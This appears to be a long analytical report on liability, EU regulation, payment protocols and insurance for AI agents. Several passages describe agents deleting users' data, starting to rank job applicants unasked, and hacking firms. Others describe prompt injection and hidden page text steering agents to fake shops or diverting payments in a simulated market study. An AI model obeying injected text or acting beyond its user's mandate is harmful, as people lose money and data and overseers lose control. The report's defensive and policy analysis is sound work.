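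Negligence and strict liability should both lead the company to add the safeguard. Under negligence, a company that skips it is careless and has to pay for the loss. Under strict liability, the company has to pay whether or not it was careless. Under either rule, it can spend $10,000 to avoid an expected cost of $20,000.

The two rules lead to different results if the safeguard only reduces the risk to 0.5%, which leaves an expected loss of $5,000. Under negligence, the customer bears that loss because the company was careful. Under strict liability, the company bears it, so its total expected cost is $15,000. If the tool brings in only $12,000, a company under a negligence rule will still sell it, even though it costs more than it brings in once the customer's losses are included. Strict liability would make the company improve the tool or withdraw it.

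Under a negligence rule, customers must also prove that the company was careless. If they can do so in only 40% of cases, because logs are missing or experts are expensive, skipping the original safeguard costs the company an expected $8,000, so it saves money by being careless. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, although customers must still prove that the agent caused the loss. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes such a rule for whoever runs the model and predicts that AI companies would invest much more in safeguards.

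But customers can take precautions too. If PocketOS had known that Cursor would pay for every deletion, it would have had less reason to keep a separate backup. Courts could reduce awards to careless customers, but they would then have to judge carelessness, which is part of what strict liability is supposed to avoid.

Neither rule works well if the company can't pay. A company with $300,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so skipping the original safeguard costs it an expected $6,000. The safeguard costs $10,000, so under either rule the company expects to save money by skipping it. A customer who loses $1 million will recover at most $300,000. The safeguard makes financial sense for the company only if it has more than $500,000 to lose.

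Strict liability can even give the company less incentive to be careful than negligence does. With the safeguard that leaves a 0.5% risk, the threshold is still $500,000 under negligence but rises to about $667,000 under strict liability, because the company must pay for some accidents even when it has been careful. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged careful companies less.

A contractual cap on liability affects incentives the same way a lack of assets does. If the toolmaker's terms limit its liability to $2,400, its expected liability from skipping the safeguard is $48, however rich it is. A change from negligence to strict liability would therefore do little for a customer like PocketOS unless legislators also restricted such caps.

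## The European Union's AI Act and product liability law

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, was adopted in 2024. It covers AI agents without naming them, but its strictest rules don't start until December 2027. The new Product Liability Directive makes companies pay for harm from defective software even without proof that they were careless, and it applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It should help a consumer whose family photos an agent destroys, but not a company that loses its business database, as PocketOS briefly did.

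### How the AI Act reaches agents

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". A program that reads an inbox and deletes files easily fits this definition. The European Commission's FAQ, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, confirms that agents are not a separate category and that the existing rules cover them, though it calls the Commission's views on agents preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that legislators defined AI by its function so that they wouldn't have to rewrite the definition whenever the technology changed.

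The Act places most duties on the developer, which it calls the "provider", and some on the deployer. Someone who uses Muse only at home isn't a deployer and has no duties. For everyone else, the duties depend mainly on what the system is for.

- The Act bans nine practices outright, including manipulation that causes significant harm.
- It treats a system as high-risk if it has certain uses in eight areas, such as hiring, education and credit, or if it is a safety part of certain regulated products. The developer must then manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it.
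- A system that deals directly with people must let them know that it is AI, unless this is obvious.

An agent that only tidies a calendar is not high-risk, so few of these rules affect it, but separate rules apply to the language model inside it. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it belongs in this group.

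A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It names four risks that these developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that the code also calls for testing models with tools and scaffolding, which is closer to how an agent works than testing single answers.

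### Which duties apply in December 2026

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems a few days before most of them were due to start.

| Rule | Starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | February 2025 | An agent pressures a vulnerable user into ruinous purchases |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | A model developer must assess whether its model could carry out cyberattacks |
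| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | An agent emails a job applicant |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material | December 2, 2026 | An agent edits a photo of a colleague |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 | An agent ranks job applicants |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | An agent controls a safety function in a machine |

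The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The omnibus also relaxed the duty to promote AI literacy among staff, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

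The Act generally exempts agents and other AI systems from its high-risk rules if they are already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Developers update agents often, so many agents could lose this exemption, for example when their developers switch them to a new model.

The Commission is already enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. In August it used its new powers for the first time, asking leading developers for information on safety and cybersecurity (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on December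 6 that formal investigations could open that month over agents that had hacked four firms, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies could argue that the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market.

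### Sorting agents by intended purpose

Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, the use its developer specifies in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. That works for a credit-scoring program, which has one purpose, but a general agent gets a new task with each request and chooses its own steps. *Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose its "foundational flaw".

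The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to prevent developers from keeping an agent out of the high-risk category with one line in the terms of service. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if its developer presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer isn't enough if the marketing promotes those uses.

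The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may set a high bar for developers. The presumption could also make many ordinary office agents high-risk, even though few of their users will ever screen a job applicant. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

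### An office agent starts to screen job applicants

Suppose an accounting firm in Dublin buys a general agent for email, calendars and documents. The firm advertises a junior post and receives 180 applications. The office manager gives the agent a few chores, then asks it to do more. The European Commission's draft examples for recruitment suggest the following classification.

| Task | Likely classification |
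|---|---|
| Acknowledging applications by email | Exempt |
| Scheduling interviews | Exempt |
| Filing CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Checking a license against an official register | Exempt |
| Scoring the applicants and listing the best five | High-risk |
| Searching applicants' social media and rating each as a low or high risk | High-risk |

The agent's use becomes high-risk under the AI Act when the manager types "Which five should we interview?", even though the firm hasn't installed anything or signed a new contract. An agent told to "sort out the applications" could also start scoring them without being asked.

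An approval point wouldn't take the agent out of the high-risk category. The European Commission states in the draft that a developer can't exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement. Splitting the work between agents wouldn't exempt it either. If one agent extracts skills from the CVs and another uses them to sort the applicants, the two count as a single system under the draft.

Who has to meet the high-risk requirements depends on how the developer described its product. If the developer advertised the agent for "any office task", the agent was probably high-risk from the start, and the developer should have complied before selling it. If the developer clearly and consistently excluded hiring, the accounting firm has changed the intended purpose. Under Article 25, the firm then takes on the developer's duties, so it has to document and test a system it didn't build.

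Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, to help companies in this position, the omnibus now requires the original developer to give the new one technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. This doesn't apply if the original developer clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses, so the wording that shifts the duties to the accounting firm would probably also exempt the developer from helping.

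The law is less clear if the agent starts scoring job applicants without being asked. Article 25 covers a company that modifies a system's intended purpose, and arguably neither the developer nor the firm using the agent did. A regulator could respond that the firm modified the purpose by using the scores. The developer could avoid this dispute by making the agent refuse to rank applicants, as well as excluding hiring in its documentation.

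The high-risk duties do not yet apply to the firm in December 2026, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on discrimination law and the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. Like its British counterpart, the GDPR restricts significant decisions that are solely automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to the agent's list of five.

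### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 will require the developer of a high-risk agent to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not help much, since even experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions.

At the accounting firm, the manager sees five names and can reject any of them. But if the agent misread a foreign degree and ranked a strong applicant 140th, the manager can't see the mistake on the screen. Random checks of low-ranked applications, like the shoe shop's checks on refunds, would catch some of these mistakes.

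Someone can stop the agent only if they are watching it, and they may override its decisions too late. If the agent has sent 175 rejections, some of those applicants will have accepted other jobs before anyone notices a mistake. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems built to work largely without people.

### Covering agents and governing them well

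The Future Society, a nonprofit, argued in its June 2025 report *Ahead of the Curve* that the Act covers agents. The report, by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet, treats an agent as a general-purpose model with scaffolding around it. The rules for general-purpose models apply to the model, and the high-risk rules apply to the whole system if its use counts as high-risk. In a talk on the report, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet adds that model developers bear particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources.

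This convincingly answers whether the Act applies, and the Commission takes the same view in its FAQ. But in later work with Gardhouse and Kolt, Oueslati finds that the Act's duties often don't suit agents. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which presupposes a correct answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no correct answer to measure it against.

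Model developers also can't foresee every risk that arises when another company connects their model to particular tools. The code of practice acknowledges that agents can cause harm together even if each agent's output is harmless. But Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, object that the code gives no guidance on how to reduce this risk or whether model developers are responsible for doing so.

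The Act also does little for people after an agent has harmed them. Its fines go to public budgets, so anyone who wants compensation has to claim it under another law.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Under a directive from 1985, manufacturers in the EU are liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software. Its replacement, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

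A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product, whether it can keep learning after its release, and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. An agent's mistake therefore doesn't automatically create liability. If an agent misfiles one document in 100,000, a court might find that it is still as safe as people are entitled to expect.

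The developer usually holds the logs, so a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order it to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets. It must also presume a defect in certain situations, unless the developer proves otherwise:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
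- The technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

The presumption for complex technology can also cover the causal link. The presumption about safety rules will at first have limited use against agents, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply yet and most agents aren't high-risk.

### Updates and new attacks

A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that arose after it sold the product. The directive removes this defense for software updates that the manufacturer controls. If an agent worked well when it was sold but a later update from its developer made it delete the wrong files, the developer is liable for that defect. The developer is also liable if it fails to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe.

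This could matter for prompt injection, since attackers find new methods after an agent's release. The developer can't reduce its liability just because a criminal exploited the defect. The developer might argue that scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, which is a defense in most cases. But that defense seems weak, because developers know about prompt injection even though they can't fully prevent it. A better argument would be that people aren't entitled to expect perfect resistance to prompt injection.

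Products that reached the market by December 9, 2026, stay under the old rules. An agent launched in November could still come under the new directive if its developer later makes a substantial modification to it.

EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date, December 9, as the deadline for the 27 member states to write the directive into national law. It is unclear how many will meet it. France enacted the 1985 directive almost ten years late. A delay would hurt claimants, because a consumer can't use a directive by itself to sue a private company. The consumer would have to persuade a court to read existing national law in line with the directive, or sue the state for being late.

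### A consumer loses family photos

Suppose Elena, who lives in Bologna, subscribes to a new agent in 2027, after Italy has enacted the directive. She asks it to remove duplicate photos from her online storage, and it deletes 9,000 originals. A recovery service restores 6,000 of them and charges her €1,500.

Elena can claim because she is an individual and the directive covers the destruction of data that isn't used for professional purposes. She can ask for the agent's logs, and if the developer defies a court order to disclose them, the court will presume a defect. She can also argue that deleting originals is an obvious malfunction when the agent was asked to delete duplicates. The developer's terms of service can't exclude or limit its liability, whereas liability caps would probably have defeated most of PocketOS's claim.

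The developer might answer that Elena clicked "delete permanently". If she was careless, the court can reduce her compensation. But if the screen showed a message that she was deleting 9,000 duplicates, that misleading message would support her claim that the agent was defective.

Even if she wins, she may not receive much. The €1,500 is a financial loss, so she can recover it. The 3,000 missing photos probably have no market value, and whether she gets anything for the distress depends on national law. If she had a free backup of everything, she might have no financial loss. Few people would hire a lawyer over €1,500, so the directive may work best when a consumer organization sues on behalf of thousands of users, which EU law allows.

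### A company loses its database

Suppose the same agent deletes the booking database of a bicycle rental company in Lyon, and the company loses €300,000. The defect is identical and the loss is 200 times larger, but the company can't claim under the directive. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes the directive as covering damage to natural persons, which excludes companies. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, so a self-employed person who rented out bicycles, though a natural person, would have no claim either.

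The directive excludes physical objects only if their owner uses them exclusively for work, but it excludes data used even partly for work. A self-employed designer could claim for a laptop that she uses both for work and at home, but not for photos that she uses for both. According to the directive's preamble, covering such data could lead to too many lawsuits.

The rental company's customers would also have no claim under the directive. A family whose booking disappears may have to pay more for other bicycles, but the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

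One defense of these limits is that businesses can keep backups, buy insurance and negotiate contracts. This is reasonable for a bank, but less so for a small rental company, which has little more bargaining power than Elena and more to lose.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have covered companies as well as individuals. It would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, but it wouldn't have made anyone liable without fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. They could also have presumed a causal link if the defendant had breached a relevant duty and the breach had probably influenced what the AI did. The proposal applied to any damage that national law compensates, which can include discrimination and financial loss.

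The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Critics thought the proposal overlapped with the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive, and that companies needed time to adapt to those laws before the EU added another. They could also point out that claimants would still have had to prove fault, which is often the hardest part of a claim.

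Axel Voss, the German politician who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, argued that withdrawing it would create legal uncertainty and benefit big technology companies. The Product Liability Directive overlapped with the proposal only partly, since it does not cover discrimination, purely financial losses or harm to business data, all of which agents that work in offices are likely to cause.

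But the proposal would have helped the company in Lyon only a little. A booking agent isn't high-risk, so the disclosure rule wouldn't have applied. The court would have presumed a causal link only if it found that proving one was excessively difficult.

### What national law must now supply

The rental company's chances therefore depend on the country. French law generally makes people pay for any damage their fault causes, including purely financial loss. The company could sue the developer of the underlying model even without a contract, but it would have to prove fault. German tort law mostly protects specific interests, such as health and property, and usually doesn't cover purely financial loss. A German company could argue that the deletion damaged its property if the data was on its own disks, but this is harder if the disks belong to a cloud provider.

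The main claim against the company that sold the agent would be for breach of contract. Contractual limits on liability are somewhat weaker than in the United States. French courts won't enforce a limit that deprives the seller's essential obligation of its substance. German courts often reject standard terms that exclude liability for gross negligence, even in contracts between businesses.

If an applicant whom the Dublin firm rejected can show facts that suggest discrimination, EU equality law requires the firm to prove that there was none. Those facts are hard to find when an agent did the ranking. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a court could count a refusal to give any information against the employer. Once the high-risk rules start, the AI Act will let people in her position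 ask the employer to explain the AI system's role in the decision.

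## Payments by agents and the economics behind them

When an agent buys the wrong pair of shoes, few people will sue, so payment rules and the shop's returns policy usually determine who loses the money. Payment rules are written for purchases that a human approved. New systems replace the human's click with a signed mandate, a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. A mandate can show whether the agent broke a limit, but it doesn't settle who pays. Agents also threaten the advertising income of shopping platforms, which helps explain why platforms want to control agents' access.

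### Why card payments assume a human

When someone pays by card online, the bank sees the amount, the shop and some data about the device. It infers from the click that the cardholder saw the price and agreed to it. If the payment looks risky, the bank may ask for a code or a fingerprint. Fraud software also checks for signs of automation, because criminals use bots to test stolen card numbers.

When an agent makes a purchase, a correct card number no longer shows that the shopper saw the cart, and a legitimate agent can look like a criminal's bot. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference in November, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

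### Google's protocol step by step

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2, which lets an agent pay while its user is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance. According to Eco, a payments company, AP2 produces a record of approval that a card, bank or stablecoin system can rely on. The protocol doesn't move money itself.

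Suppose Priya, who lives in Chicago, tells her agent on Monday to spend up to $150 on running shoes by Friday. She wants shoes for road running. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase could go like this:

1. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate lists acceptable shoes and shops. The payment mandate names her card, the $150 maximum and the Friday deadline.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows Priya both drafts. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the software signs them. The mandates include the agent's cryptographic key, so another program can't use them.
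3. The agent finds a pair and fills a cart. The shop signs the cart, which fixes the item and the price.
4. The agent signs a final version of each mandate for this cart and presents it together with the version that Priya signed.
5. The company that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate against her limits. It then releases a payment token for this purchase.
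6. The shop checks that the cart matches the checkout mandate, including the list of shoes.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart, and Priya's bank approves or declines the charge. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

If Priya is available at step 3, she can approve the finished cart herself.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. Ordinary software, not a language model, makes each check. A hijacked agent could still choose badly, but it couldn't get an order over the spending limit past the wallet. It might get two orders through on one mandate, however. AP2 forbids an agent to use a mandate for two carts at once, but wallets and processors may reject the second order and don't have to.

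The payment mandate goes to the wallet, the card network and the processor, so a shop that uses an outside processor needn't learn that Priya would pay $150. If the shop knew, it might raise the price.

Turning Priya's request into rules loses some of its meaning. The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include an amount, a set of sellers and a range of dates, but the dates apply to payment, not delivery, so shoes that the agent pays for on Friday could arrive the following Tuesday. The checkout mandate identifies shoes by product code, so "road running" has to become a list of codes. A short list gives Priya more protection but could exclude the best offer.

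### A card and a stablecoin alternative

Mastercard launched a simpler option on September 17, 2026. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that cardholders can give an agent a virtual card, limit its spending, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval before checkout. Visa was still deploying its comparable product at the time.

Mastercard also has a record of what the user authorized, called Verifiable Intent. Mastercard developed it with Google, writes Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's technology chief, and both companies have contributed their work to the alliance, so it isn't really a rival to AP2. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is writing the payment specifications. The two networks are also working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol, as Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle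 the fear factor in agentic commerce*.

x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025, works without a card. It uses stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar, and takes its name from an old web status code, 402, for "Payment Required". An agent requests a page or some data, and the server replies with a price and an address for payment. The agent signs a transfer and repeats the request. The server, or a company working for it, checks the transfer and records it on a blockchain, and the agent gets what it asked for. Version 2, from December 2025, made it easier to use different blockchains and conventional payment methods.

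x402 suits payments of a fraction of a cent, which card fees would make pointless. It suits Priya's shoes less well, because a completed stablecoin transfer has no built-in chargeback, the procedure by which a bank takes a disputed card payment back from a shop. She would depend on the shop to return her $139. A mandate can still limit such a payment, and AP2 offers sample code that pays through x402. Mastercard has moved in the same direction with a scheme for automated business payments that covers both cards and stablecoins.

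### The wrong shoes for $139

On Thursday the agent buys trail shoes for $139. The price and date are within Priya's limits, so the outcome depends on the list of acceptable shoes and what caused the mistake. The table shows who would probably bear the loss if she paid by card, and what would change if she lived in the EU.

| What went wrong | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The agent put the trail shoes on the list, and Priya signed it | Priya, unless the shop accepts returns | The shop takes the shoes back; Priya may pay the postage |
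| The shoes weren't on the list, but the payment went through | Disputed | Probably the bank at first, or the shop if she returns the shoes |
| The shop's page described trail shoes as road shoes | The shop | The shop |
| Hidden text on a page sent the agent to a fake shop, which delivered nothing | Usually the fake shop's bank, through a chargeback | The same, under card network rules |

In the first case the payment was authorized. American law lets credit card customers dispute goods that differ from what they agreed to buy, but this shop delivered what the agent ordered. American law also gives buyers no general right to return an online purchase. Buyers in the EU and Britain can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. If Priya lived there, returns law would protect her better than payment law, because she wouldn't need to prove anything about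 her agent.

A deceptive page can improve Priya's legal position, because somebody else is at fault. If the page described the trail shoes as road shoes, she has an ordinary complaint about a false description. Her case is harder if hidden text on the page made the agent prefer the most expensive pair on the list. Every check would pass, as with the veterinary clinic's overpriced supplier, and here the signed record would also make it look as if she got what she wanted.

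A list of allowed sellers would have blocked the payment to the fake shop. Without one, Priya must ask her bank to reverse the charge. US law gives her the right to dispute a credit card charge for goods that never arrived, but if she paid by debit card, she must rely mostly on the card network's own rules.

### Where "authorized" becomes disputed

The second case in the table is the difficult one. An early version of AP2 distinguished a wrong item that the user had approved from one that broke the user's signed instructions. It listed the evidence for each but let each payment network set its own liability rules. Mastercard told Fortune that the usual card protections would apply to agent purchases. When asked who would be responsible for a purchase outside the user's instructions, Mastercard referred to Verifiable Intent and didn't name anyone, according to Sataua.

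American law limits how much a consumer can lose to unauthorized debit card transfers. The limit is $50 if she quickly reports a lost or stolen card. But it doesn't apply if she gave her card or login to another person who then exceeded their authority, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* points out that it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under this exception.

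Priya could lose whether the agent counts as a person or only as a tool. If it is a person, she gave it access and the exception applies. If it is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's Assistant under a different statute, the bank can argue that she made the payment herself. The rules for both debit and credit cards also exclude payments that benefited the consumer, and Priya did receive shoes. Her best reply is that she gave the agent a mandate for certain shoes, not general access to her card, and that the companies that were supposed to check the mandate let through a purchase outside it.

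The EU's payment directive gives her a better starting position. A payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, and the bank has to prove that consent. A record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough. If the bank can't prove consent, it must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects her of fraud. She could lose this protection if she was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring repeated warnings about the agent.

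However, European law makes an unattended purchase harder to set up. For most online payments, the customer's authentication must be specific to the amount and the payee. On Monday, Priya's bank would know neither. It could ask her to approve the finished cart, but then the purchase would no longer be unattended. The shop could instead charge her under an earlier agreement, as subscription services do, but that is awkward if the agent hasn't chosen a shop yet.

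On the panel that PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This has some appeal, since the developer can improve the agent and spread the cost of its mistakes over millions of users. But a shop that ignored a valid mandate could have prevented the loss more cheaply. New York's financial regulator is still working out how its consumer protections apply, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*. Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, told Payments Dive that "the rules here are not fully formed yet".

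### Who profits from cheaper search

A person might compare three shops, while an agent can compare 50. That should push prices down and help small shops that can't afford to advertise. But it hurts platforms that charge sellers for shoppers' attention. Amazon earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and an agent may ignore those ads. Platforms also lose the chance to suggest socks to someone buying shoes, and to learn from what customers looked at but didn't buy.

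Suppose a shop normally spends $12 on advertising to sell a $139 pair. If an agent finds the shop without the advertising and its developer takes a 3% commission, the shop pays $4.17 and saves $7.83. Competition may pass some of this on to Priya. But if half the shop's customers come to depend on the same agent, its developer can raise the commission toward $12 and take the saving for itself, because the shop would lose too many customers by refusing.

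Payment companies are also racing to set standards. Phil Bruno of the payments company ACI Worldwide told Fortune that this race is a "land grab" that could keep commerce in their systems for decades. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that in business payments, the most valuable position increasingly belongs to whoever determines what the software may do.

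All this depends on people letting agents buy things. In an ACI-commissioned survey of fashion shoppers in the United States and Britain, only 7% said they would let an AI assistant buy without their approval under conditions they had set. More than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. Choosing is part of the pleasure of buying fashion, so people may feel differently about routine purchases such as printer paper.

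### Open, paid or exclusive access

A platform that can recognize agents has three main options, whatever the courts decide about hacking law. The first is open access, which lets any agent that identifies itself shop for a customer. This gives users the widest choice and lets new developers compete. The platform still has to pay for its servers, and it might recover lost advertising income by charging sellers more.

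Charging agents for access would compensate the platform. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began testing a system that lets websites charge AI crawlers for each page, and x402 could collect similar fees from shopping agents. However, a platform with its own agent could set a price that no rival can afford. Publishing a fee that is the same for everyone would reduce this risk, although even a modest fee is harder on a small developer than on Meta or Google.

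Under an exclusive deal, the platform admits one partner's agent and blocks the rest. Online search offers a precedent. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, largely to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, and a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through such agreements. Exclusive deals between shops and agents could be worse for users in one respect, because Priya can switch search engines in a few seconds but may not know that her agent had no access to the cheapest pair.

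Smaller merchants face the same choice and may leave it to a payment company. Mastercard (2026) advertises Agent Connect partly as a way for merchants to decide which platforms and agents can access their products. This is convenient for a shop with no engineers, but it could give card networks influence over which agents merchants admit.

### What happens when agents trade with each other

Lower search costs help only if agents choose well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested this in a simulated market. Some agents represented customers who wanted Mexican food or a building contractor, and others represented the businesses. The agents could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The larger market had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

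They scored each purchase with a simple formula:

Utility = (value × fit) − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer needs and 0 if anything is missing. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the requested items, so a customer who wants a meal with an average price of $12 values it at $24. If the meal costs $10, the customer gains $14 when the order is correct and loses $10 when the requested outdoor seating is missing.

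When the customer's agent automatically received the three best matches, customers' total gain came close to the best possible with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results were worse when agents had to search for themselves. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they could see.

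The models also strongly favored the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose a later one. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although their own figures show only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. In a real market, this would reward a shop more for answering first than for lowering its price.

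The researchers then let businesses cheat with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors and prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and prompt injections often redirected all their payments to the cheating business. Although Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best, it still had a severe bias toward the first offer, so a security test alone wouldn't show whether an agent shops well.

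These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. A developer could also fix much of the first-offer problem without a better model, by making the agent wait for several offers before deciding. The experiment left out conflicts of interest, since the customers' agents had instructions to get them the best deal. An agent whose developer earns commissions could do worse for its customer.

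A newer experiment by Anthropic, *Project Deal* (2026), used real goods. In an office marketplace, Claude agents interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated for them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some employees the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus got about $2.70 more for an item as a seller and paid about $2.50 less as a buyer, large differences given a median price of $12. Employees with Haiku rated their deals about as fair as employees with Opus did.

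The participants were colleagues trading small items, so the gap may be a different size for a car or an apartment. But the result suggests that people with a worse agent might not notice they are losing money, whereas a human shopper can at least see that a salesperson is more experienced. If better agents cost more, richer customers could get better prices from the same shops, and even a 2% bargaining advantage would matter on a home.

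### Insurance for agents' mistakes

Insurance could pay for mistakes like the trail shoes without a dispute about who authorized what. If one purchase in 200 goes wrong and costs $40 on average after returns, covering each purchase costs 20 cents plus the insurer's expenses. A developer could include this in its commission. Such losses are easy to price because they are small, frequent and mostly unrelated.

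Insurers are more nervous about larger losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. Exclusions like Berkley's matter more for office agents, because general liability policies mostly cover injuries and physical damage and wouldn't have paid for a deleted database anyway. A business's old policy may no longer cover the agents it uses.

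Specialist insurers have started to fill the gap. In 2025 the startup Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy helps when an update breaks an agent that used to work, but it may not pay for an agent that makes mistakes at its usual rate. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance for those that pass. Insurers can act a little like regulators by charging less for agents with hard spending limits or refusing to cover agents without them.

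The greatest difficulty for insurers is that many agents share a few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 small firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $50,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $5 million, and will almost never see more than 130. Suppose instead that all the firms use the same model, and the only risk is a 1% chance per year of a faulty update that hits them all. The average yearly loss is still $5 million, but in a year with a faulty update the insurer owes $500 million, which is 100 times its yearly premiums if it charges only the average loss.

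Real failures would fall between these extremes, since firms give their agents different tools and limits, but nobody has enough data to say where. Developers replace models every few months, so last year's insurance claims are a poor guide to next year's. Attacks that work on one company's model also often work on another's. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not an agent failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

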